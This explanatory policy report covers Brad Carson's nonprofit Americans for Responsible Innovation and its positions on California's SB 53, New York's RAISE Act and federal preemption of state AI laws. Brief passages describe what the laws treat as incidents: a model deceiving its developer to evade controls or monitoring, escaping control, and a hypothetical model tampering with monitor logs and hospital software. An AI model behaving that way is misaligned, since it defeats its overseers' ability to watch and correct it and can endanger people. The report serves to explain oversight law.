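# Brad Carson and Americans for Responsible Innovation on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

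## Who is Brad Carson, and how did his group come to state AI laws?

Brad Carson is an American lawyer and former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that lobbies for rules on artificial intelligence. ARI began as a federal policy group, but in 2025 it campaigned against proposals in Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. Two of the laws at stake are California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. Both require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) treat the laws' convergence as more important than their differences.

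Carson represented Oklahoma's second district in the House from 2001 to 2005. He became the Army's general counsel in 2012 and Under Secretary of the Army in 2014, and then ran personnel policy at the Pentagon as an acting under secretary of defense until April 2016. He became president of the University of Tulsa in 2021 and stayed for more than a year after ARI's public launch, then left at the end of May 2025 to concentrate on the nonprofit.

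Carson became interested in AI while working for the Army. He told Axios, for *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), that as under secretary he realized the technology would revolutionize warfare. After ChatGPT came out, he decided that lawmakers and federal agencies also needed advice on AI's civilian uses, and that it should come from a team that drew on both parties and was based away from Silicon Valley.

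### A group built for Washington

Carson and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023 and launched it on March 6, 2024. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) describes its mission as helping American policymakers govern fast-moving technologies while protecting the public and leaving room for innovation. It lists three areas of work: national security, current harms such as algorithmic bias, and emerging risks that may grow unpredictably as AI improves.

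ARI's early program was almost entirely federal. Carson thought government already knew how to regulate dangerous industries and could adapt the same tools to AI. According to Axios, ARI wanted an oversight board for AI auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for the auditors of public companies. It also wanted cloud providers to check who was renting their computers to train AI, as banks check their customers. Its other proposals were incident databases like those in cybersecurity and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that ARI saw as the likely lead regulator. The bills ARI backed in its first year, including the Future of AI Innovation Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual intimate images, were also federal.

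Carson said at the launch that the public interest needed an advocate and that technology companies had too many conflicts of interest to be one. ARI's funding rules follow from that. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, the group takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities and operates independently of its donors. The funding restriction does not apply to Public First, the political network that Carson co-founded in 2025. The two founders provided ARI's seed money and wrote in 2024 that individuals funded the group. Foundations have since contributed too, and ARI now lists Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving among its supporters. Coefficient Giving was formerly Open Philanthropy, whose *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years,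 made under its program on potential risks from advanced AI.

### What the laws are about

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, describes them as large systems that learn from vast datasets and serve many applications. SB 53 defines them more precisely, as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 mathematical operations. This threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability. Staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in their 2025 analysis of the bill that progress in AI has come mostly from "scaling", meaning more resources for training, so the most advanced models at any moment are generally those that took the most computation to train.

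One reason to put special duties on the developers of these models, rather than on everyone who uses AI, is the kind of harm lawmakers had in mind: help with making biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without supervision, and models that evade their developer's control. Such weapons and cyberattacks used to require an expert. Developers also know more than anyone else about what their models can do. A third reason is the cost of development. Encode Justice, a sponsor of California's earlier AI bill, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) that a model above the threshold would cost at least $100 million to develop, which keeps most start-ups and universities out of the law's reach.

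The stand-in is rough because training is getting more efficient, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the line. The Chinese company DeepSeek has become the standard example of a smaller firm with a very capable model.

Lawmakers can regulate these developers through liability or through transparency. A liability rule holds a developer responsible for harm, or for poor precautions against it, and in a dispute a court decides whether the precautions were good enough. A transparency rule requires the developer to publish what it does about the danger, and penalizes it for failing to publish, making false statements or breaking its published commitments. The government then doesn't have to define a safe model in advance, which is useful while experts still disagree about the risks, and the disclosures provide evidence in the meantime. The drawback is that a developer with modest commitments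 can comply just by keeping them.

Under preemption, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress may also try to bar the states from regulating a field without setting federal rules in their place, which is the possibility that matters most here. In May 2025 the House's budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws. More than thirty California legislators from both parties wrote to the House leadership in protest, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

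### SB 1047, and what Carson said about its veto

California had first tried a much stricter law, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models above the same computing threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, including the ability to shut the system down. Before release, developers would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. The bill also provided for outside auditors and a new state Board of Frontier Models.

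If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty for violating these duties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense. For a $100 million training run, that would be $10 million and $30 million.

In June 2024, the committee's staff thought none of this was onerous, since developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. But the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse of their models. Google, Meta and OpenAI also fought the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that opponents' central complaint was that SB 1047 regulated how companies develop models, when the law should address harms from the models' use. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle national security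 risks.

Eight California Democrats in the US House, led by Representative Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill. They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence.

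ARI published Carson's response in MacKenzie's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Legislation*, under a line calling on Congress to pass a nationwide framework. Carson said the intense debate showed how much people wanted lawmakers to get AI right. He said the issue affected the innovation economy and national security, and that "it impacts all fifty states, not just California". Although Newsom had vetoed this bill, Carson said the debate was only beginning and Congress could still pass "AI legislation that meets the needs of the entire country". ARI then pointed to bipartisan federal proposals: full funding for NIST's AI Safety Institute, guidelines for third-party audits of models, and tighter export controls.

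Carson expressed neither regret nor approval when SB 1047 was vetoed, which suggests ARI had stayed neutral on the bill. Consistent with that, ARI was not among the 39 organizations that had registered support with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection by June 2024, nor among the registered opponents. Groups could still register after June, so the list alone is not conclusive, but an organization that had endorsed the bill would almost certainly have expressed disappointment at the veto. The Center for AI Policy (2024), another advocacy group, told the Financial Times that the veto ignored an urgent need and that states could not wait for Congress. Carson drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that it was now Congress's turn to act.

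He did like at least one part of the bill, its whistleblower protections. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* announced a letter from Carson to Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's delegation who had asked Newsom for the veto. Carson reminded them that they had spoken well of those protections and asked them to lead on similar ones in Congress. He argued that non-disclosure agreements had stopped employees of AI companies from telling federal officials about risks. The request was shrewd, because Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported those provisions even while urging him to shelve the bill.

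The federal effort continued through the autumn. On October 21, ARI and ITI, a technology industry trade association, wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers that Congress was in a position to act on AI that year (ITI and ARI, 2024).

### The working group and the narrower bill

In California, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier models from a working group of outside experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, while the group was still working, and said he was following its work closely. The group published its final report in June. Wiener's office then changed the bill to match it more closely, as Tech Policy Press reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About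 SB53*.

The report proposed judging AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that already posed by older technology such as search engines. Its main remedy was disclosure, and it cited as a warning the tobacco industry, which knew its products were harmful and hid it. The working group also recommended a system for reporting incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It noted that existing whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, yet a company might seriously endanger the public by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

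SB 53 adopted all three remedies. Encode (2025) explicitly made this connection in a coalition letter supporting the bill, and noted that employees could report evidence of catastrophic risk as well as violations of the statute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of Governor Newsom (2025) said it built on the report's recommendations.

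SB 53 did not fully match the working group's advice. The group had stressed independent evaluation of safety practices, but late amendments removed the independent audits that the bill would have required from 2030. The group had also warned against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek as its example, but SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Business groups that wanted changes quoted that warning to the bill's author.

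ARI is not among the supporters or opponents of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September 2025, though the supporters numbered in the dozens. It became involved in state AI law through the fight over federal preemption. Carson had asked Congress for a national framework in 2024. A year later Congress had not produced one, and some of its members were seeking a moratorium to stop states from acting in the meantime. ARI collected statements against the moratorium from national figures, held a press conference with state lawmakers and helped run petitions.

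When preemption came up again around the annual defense bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized a letter led by the National Whistleblower Center and signed by, among others, current and former employees of leading AI companies. The signatories wanted federal whistleblower protections, which Carson had also requested from California's delegation after the veto, but they told Congress not to give up state AI laws in exchange.

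## What do the two laws require, and what did Carson value in them?

The state laws that those employees wanted Congress to leave alone mostly require developers to publish and report information. Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release, which is one of ARI's complaints about SB 53.

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. Computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside analysts' estimate that only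 a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though other major labs would probably cross it soon. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update these definitions.

The heaviest duty, which applies only to large developers, is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and the risks of models the company uses internally. The company decides how to address each of these points. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish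 the new version with a justification within 30 days.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. Dangerous information doesn't count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

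Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A company complies if it includes all this in a system card, the technical document that labs often publish with a model.

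Because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public doesn't see these summaries. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

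Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if harm has already happened: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and no one had yet been harmed, the theft would not meet the definition. The fourth kind is reportable even if nobody has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

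The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The late amendments removed protection for contractors. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees in other jobs.

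Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. Only large developers face these penalties, which apply if they fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or break their own framework. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish its report and disclose incidents, but it faces no fine under this provision if it doesn't. For the smallest company in the large category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

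SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power for research. A 14-member consortium of academics, labor representatives, public-interest advocates and AI experts would draw up the plan, but this provision takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

### How New York's law differs

The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 was a stronger and rather different law, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced its text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that RAISE had originally covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The final version uses California's definition. Phillips-Robins and Singer call the remaining differences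 "minor but meaningful". The main ones, in the amended text published by the New York State Senate, are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement, plus a share of the office's costs |
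| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

The new office may matter more than the shorter deadline. It sits inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank and insurance regulator, and can write rules to implement RAISE. It may also consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the statute lists, such as follow-up information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. Its only regulatory authority under that law is to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's. Under RAISE, developers need the New York office's agreement to submit internal-risk summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas under SB 53 they set the schedule themselves and tell the state. New York's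 office can't redefine which models the law covers, but it can recommend such changes to the legislature in the annual reports it must produce from 2028.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more. It contains nothing about safety. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. Operating without a current statement costs $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty. Large developers share the cost of administering the law through fees.

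RAISE also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### One incident in both states

Suppose a large developer with staff in California and New York uses a frontier model to write the company's software. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2, 2027, an engineer finds that the model has been altering the logs its monitors rely on. Nobody was testing it for this behavior, and the tampering shows a materially higher risk that the model could escape the company's control. No one is in physical danger. Both laws classify this as a critical safety incident.

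In California, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, so by Wednesday, March 17. In New York, it must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The engineer's evidence is already enough for a reasonable belief, so the New York report is due by 9 a.m. on Friday, March 5.

But if the logs merely look odd on Tuesday, and the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief only at 9 a.m. the following Monday, New York's deadline moves to 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 11. The reasonable-belief test makes it risky to delay a formal finding to gain time. SB 53 has no equivalent wording about what counts as discovery, so there is more room to argue about when its 15 days begin.

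Both states ask for the same four things in the report: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may correct or add to the report later. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline could therefore send much the same report to California on the same day, so 72 hours may become the working deadline for both states.

Suppose the engineer also finds that the model has interfered with a hospital's software and that patients could die. Both laws then give the developer 24 hours from that discovery, until 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3, to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be the agency that collects ordinary incident reports. Neither law makes clear whether the urgent warning replaces the ordinary report, so a careful company would file both.

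### What Carson and ARI said about them

There is no known public statement by Carson himself on SB 53 or RAISE. The judgments on record are from his organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The fullest is an unsigned paper, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, which ARI published in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed RAISE. It assesses SB 53 as a possible national standard, which is a harder test than a state law has to meet.

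ARI called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency", reasoning that published frameworks and risk assessments let the public and independent experts criticize what companies do. It also noted that the law makes developers legally accountable for their own commitments. ARI was thus praising the framework, the transparency report and the penalty for developers that break their own frameworks. It listed incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the law's requirements but didn't single them out for praise.

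After the veto of SB 1047, the earlier California bill, Carson called whistleblower protections "urgently needed" in a letter to the state's delegation, which MacKenzie published. He also complained about non-disclosure agreements, which SB 53 addresses directly by barring developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from going to a federal authority. It is reasonable to infer that he would welcome this provision and regret that New York's law has no equivalent.

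In the paper, ARI raised four objections to using SB 53 as the federal standard. First, no one systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Second, the law doesn't require the commitments to be any good. A company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy without it. Third, the law gives no agency the power to update its coverage and reporting rules. Fourth, it provides no emergency response if a catastrophe is under way or about to happen.

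Some of this applies less to SB 53 as a state law. ARI itself observed that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably update its own statute, while Congress may take years to do so. ARI's claim that a developer who identifies a substantial catastrophic risk has no duty to reduce it is also slightly too broad, because if a company promises a particular safeguard in its framework, failing to apply it is a violation. But the company wrote the promise and can withdraw it if it publishes a justification, so ARI's point about standards holds.

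ARI preferred RAISE because the version then awaiting Hochul's decision contained standards. In the paper, ARI praised its requirements for reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and its ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI valued these because they "would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". The amended law, which takes effect in 2027, has no such ban and no general requirement that safeguards be reasonable, so ARI's praise for the earlier version is not an endorsement of it.

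The final New York law is still a modest improvement on California's by ARI's own list. The new office's power to add reporting requirements provides some of the flexibility ARI wanted. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase that SB 53 lacks. But neither law requires an independent audit or gives officials emergency power to halt a dangerous model.

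Americans for Responsible Innovation continued to worry about who decides whether to release AI systems. In a 2026 statement on a federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, it questioned leaving that decision to labs with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems", but gave the bill credit for a mechanism that would let the government halt deployment.

The sponsors of RAISE, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, were warmer about SB 53 than ARI was. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), they called the California law groundbreaking and "pro-safety and pro-innovation", and presented their own bill as doing a similar job.

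### Does disclosure do too little, or ask too much?

Like ARI, Hamid Ekbia, who directs Syracuse University's Autonomous Systems Policy Institute, thinks SB 53 relies too much on insiders. In his view, the law puts the burden on whistleblowers when it should hold companies accountable, but it might be the best available in an anti-regulatory climate (Munoz, 2025, *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*). Even Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to ARI's paper.

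Supporters answer that disclosure is a place to start. Brookings describes California's approach as beginning with structured transparency and building the evidence base. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the law with having almost no rules, saying in a California State Senate press release that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

Supporters are right that SB 53 changes something. Before it, a lab could quietly abandon a voluntary safety policy. Now a large developer has to publish the change and its reasons, and may have to pay a penalty if it breaks the policy while it is still in force. But a breach might go undetected, because the agencies depend heavily on what the companies tell them. The most sensitive information, about models in internal use, reaches the state in summaries that the companies write themselves. Outside experts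 can criticize a weak framework, but they can't easily tell whether a company is following the framework it published.

Other critics thought the laws required too much. The trade association NetChoice told Hochul in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) that the June 2025 version would make developers, instead of malicious users, liable for vague and unpredictable misuse. It also argued that RAISE would stifle innovation and raise First Amendment concerns by compelling speech. Hochul partly agreed with this kind of criticism. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

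The amendments removed much of the basis for the liability objection, because a developer no longer breaks New York's law by releasing a model that a court later considers unreasonably risky. The compelled-speech objection still applies, if anything to a larger share of the law, since the amended version consists almost entirely of disclosure requirements.

The California legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. For those companies, the added burden is mostly meeting deadlines and being accurate. Companies may make redactions to protect trade secrets and security, and both laws exempt false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The Institute for Law & AI, defending SB 1047 and RAISE against complaints about their burden, pointed out that the bills barred private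 lawsuits and capped penalties at a level unlikely to ruin the companies they covered. The amended RAISE still bars private suits and sets lower fines than the original proposal. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, a spokesperson for Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step toward balanced regulation.

These provisions give little reason to think either law would crush a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. Start-ups below that threshold have even fewer obligations, and most never train a frontier model. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, welcomed Hochul's amendments for recognizing small companies' needs. Its remaining concern was that New York had added to a growing patchwork of state rules.

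## Why does Carson want states free to act before Congress does?

Congress could end that patchwork by preempting the state laws, and Carson would not necessarily object. He wants Congress to put its own rules in place before it removes the states' rules, or at least at the same time. In June 2025 he said there was room to debate preempting a targeted set of state AI laws if Congress also passed a federal framework, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. In an ARI white paper that month, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) was even more open to preemption, calling it "not necessarily harmful" and suggesting it could spare start-ups high compliance costs.

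### States as laboratories

The best-known argument for letting states go first comes from Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to enter the ice business. Brandeis dissented, writing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states, or Congress, could then copy what worked.

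Daschle, Steinberg and Beier applied this idea to AI in *Don't Silence the States on AI* (2025), arguing that people are only beginning to understand how AI will affect work and markets, so the country needs experiments more than a freeze. The argument also has supporters on the right. Jason Pye, who runs a libertarian policy organization, accepted in *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (RealClearMarkets, 2025) that state rules impose costs on businesses. But he thought Congress could learn from the states what works, and he saw no sign that Congress was about to produce its own framework.

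Neither Carson nor ARI appears to have used the laboratory metaphor about AI. Carson came closest in his 2026 Senate testimony, when he said that after Congress shielded internet platforms from liability, state legislatures found their efforts "preempted before they could be tested". Brandeis would have recognized this regret about internet law, since nobody learned whether those state rules would have worked. But Carson's main argument is that it is dangerous to protect an industry from state law before anyone has written national rules for it.

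### The 2025 moratorium

Carson first made that argument against the moratorium, which the House narrowly passed on May 22, 2025. The House version would have barred states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on June 5, would have withheld federal broadband grants from states that regulated AI. Both versions exempted laws that apply to everyone, whether or not they use AI, and laws meant to make AI easier to adopt. The House version also exempted provisions that impose criminal liability.

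Haykel compared this wording with 16 existing state laws and judged that the moratorium would likely void six, possibly void eight and was unlikely to void two. The six included Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The eight included Tennessee's protection against AI imitations of a person's voice and New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children. Haykel chose these laws as case studies, so the proportions don't apply to state law as a whole, but the list helps explain why the moratorium drew so much opposition. Haykel also warned that both versions would curb bills like RAISE, then still before the New York legislature. SB 53 would presumably have been curbed too, because its duties to document and disclose apply only to AI.

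ARI helped organize two coalitions against the moratorium, one of more than 130 advocacy groups and one of 260 state legislators, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. The legislators came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. A petition that ARI ran with Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and other nonprofits had more than 60,000 signatures by June 17, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). ARI separately says it helped gather over 25,000 petitions, which may be its share of that total. In the announcement, Carson listed transparency requirements first among the safeguards that the moratorium could "tear down".

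On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. In a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson said the vote showed that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". He said the threat to so many popular laws had mobilized people across the country.

That is probably part of the explanation, but there were also more immediate causes. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI rules and disliked the threat to internet grants. The vote also came after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a deal with Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair and the measure's main backer, on a weaker moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025) blamed the failure on serious drafting flaws and procedural problems. Brown and O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press,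 quoted a statement that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

The 99 votes against the measure overstate how unpopular it was in the Senate. It had come close to passing, and most of its supporters presumably gave up once the deal collapsed. ARI was one of more than a hundred groups in the campaign, and 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress before the legislators did. The legislators' letter may have made it easier for Republican senators to object, but there is no evidence that ARI's work changed a particular vote.

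Blackburn's reasons resembled Carson's. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, she wanted federal laws on children's online safety and privacy in place before Congress blocked the states.

In late 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. ARI announced another letter, from more than 290 state legislators, in MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The party breakdown in the announcement adds up to only 280. Congressional leaders dropped the measure in December. Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Carson complained again that there was no federal replacement.

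### The lesson Carson draws from Section 230

Carson made his case at greatest length on March 18, 2026, before the Senate Commerce Committee. The hearing marked thirty years of Section 230, the federal provision that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. His written statement, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), discussed state AI law in general and mentioned neither SB 53 nor RAISE.

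Carson's account begins with *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, in which a trial court held that a platform that moderated its users' posts could be liable for them as a publisher. The ruling penalized platforms for behaving responsibly, a narrow problem that Congress addressed in 1996 by protecting good-faith moderation. Carson thinks that protection was reasonable, but Congress also gave platforms a broad immunity for other people's content. In *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, a federal appeals court extended that immunity to platforms that knew about specific harmful posts and left them up. Later decisions applied it to recommendation algorithms and product design. Carson doesn't say whether Congress or the courts made the bigger mistake, because he thinks the outcome was the same.

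The law then stopped developing. Courts had no reason to work out when a platform should be liable for real harms, because the immunity ended cases before they reached that question. State legislatures couldn't try their own rules, and Congress found the immunity almost impossible to amend. Meanwhile the industry grew beyond anything Congress could have foreseen in 1996, when only 7% of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist.

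Carson calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry but not how. He warned that the first such law is often the last important one, since those who gain power under it can block later corrections. He argued that preempting state AI laws without a federal framework would be another meta-law. States would lose the power to apply their tort and consumer protection laws to AI, injured people would lose access to the courts before Congress had given them an alternative, and judges would have nothing to build on. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had called the moratorium "Section 230 on steroids" in 2025, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

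The analogy fits SB 53 and RAISE only in part. Neither law gives people harmed by AI a right to sue the developer, so the point about courts has little to do with them. The point about legislatures is more relevant, because if Congress had barred both laws in 2025, nobody would have found out whether publishing safety frameworks changes how AI companies behave.

Carson also overstated what preemption would do to injured people, at least if he had the 2025 moratorium in mind. As Haykel noted, the moratorium spared laws of general application, so many ordinary negligence and fraud claims would probably have survived. It would also have expired after ten years, whereas Section 230 has no end date. But ten years is a very long time in AI, and a company protected for that long would have a strong reason to lobby for an extension.

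Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a more favorable view of 1990s internet policy. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads* (Thierer, 2025), given to a House subcommittee in September 2025, he said that Congress had wisely let digital technology be "born free" and that American dominance of the industry was the result. He urged Congress to do the same for AI. He and Carson could both be right about the internet, since the same policy may have built the industry and left its victims without a remedy. For AI, the question is whether Congress could correct a permissive start later, and Carson has the better evidence on that because the broad immunity still stands after thirty years.

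### His price for preemption

Carson told the committee that if Congress wants to preempt state AI laws, the cost must include "a genuine federal framework" to fill the space. He suggested three things that the framework could include:

- Federal agencies would set liability standards for different categories of risk and could revise them as the technology changed, so Congress wouldn't have to fix them in statute.
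- The government would encourage a market for independent audits and safety certification. It could favor audited systems when it buys AI, and give companies some legal protection if they pass an outside review.
- Developers would have to carry liability insurance, priced according to what a system can do and how risky it is. Victims would then have a source of compensation, and developers would have a financial reason to reduce risk.

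SB 53 and RAISE contain none of these. New York's new office can write rules, but not on liability for harm, and neither law requires outside audits or insurance.

Carson is therefore asking Congress for much more than California and New York have obtained. A federal law that copied SB 53 would include none of his three suggestions, which is consistent with ARI's view that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard. Someone who wants uniform rules soon could fairly reply that asking for this much keeps the states in charge indefinitely. But Carson said only that a framework "could include" these elements, so he left room to bargain.

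He is also more willing to compromise than some of the states' other defenders. The California Attorney General's office told Congress that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Carson would apparently accept federal limits on state AI laws in exchange for the right federal framework.

### When one state's experiment reaches everyone

Thierer's main objection concerns Brandeis's condition that states serve as laboratories without risk to the rest of the country. He argued that the ideal fails when "just one or two large states" impose their standard on everyone, and he named California and New York. The economics of AI support him, because a company can sell different insurance policies in different states but can't sensibly train a separate model for each one. An article in Lawfare argued that labs will presumably comply with whatever training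 rules California sets, because so many of their users live there, and that the whole country then gets the resulting models. A state that prefers lighter rules has no way to try them.

This objection is strongest against laws that could keep a model off the market, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could have done, and weaker against disclosure requirements. When a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, people in Texas can read it too, and their only loss is any compliance cost passed on to them in prices.

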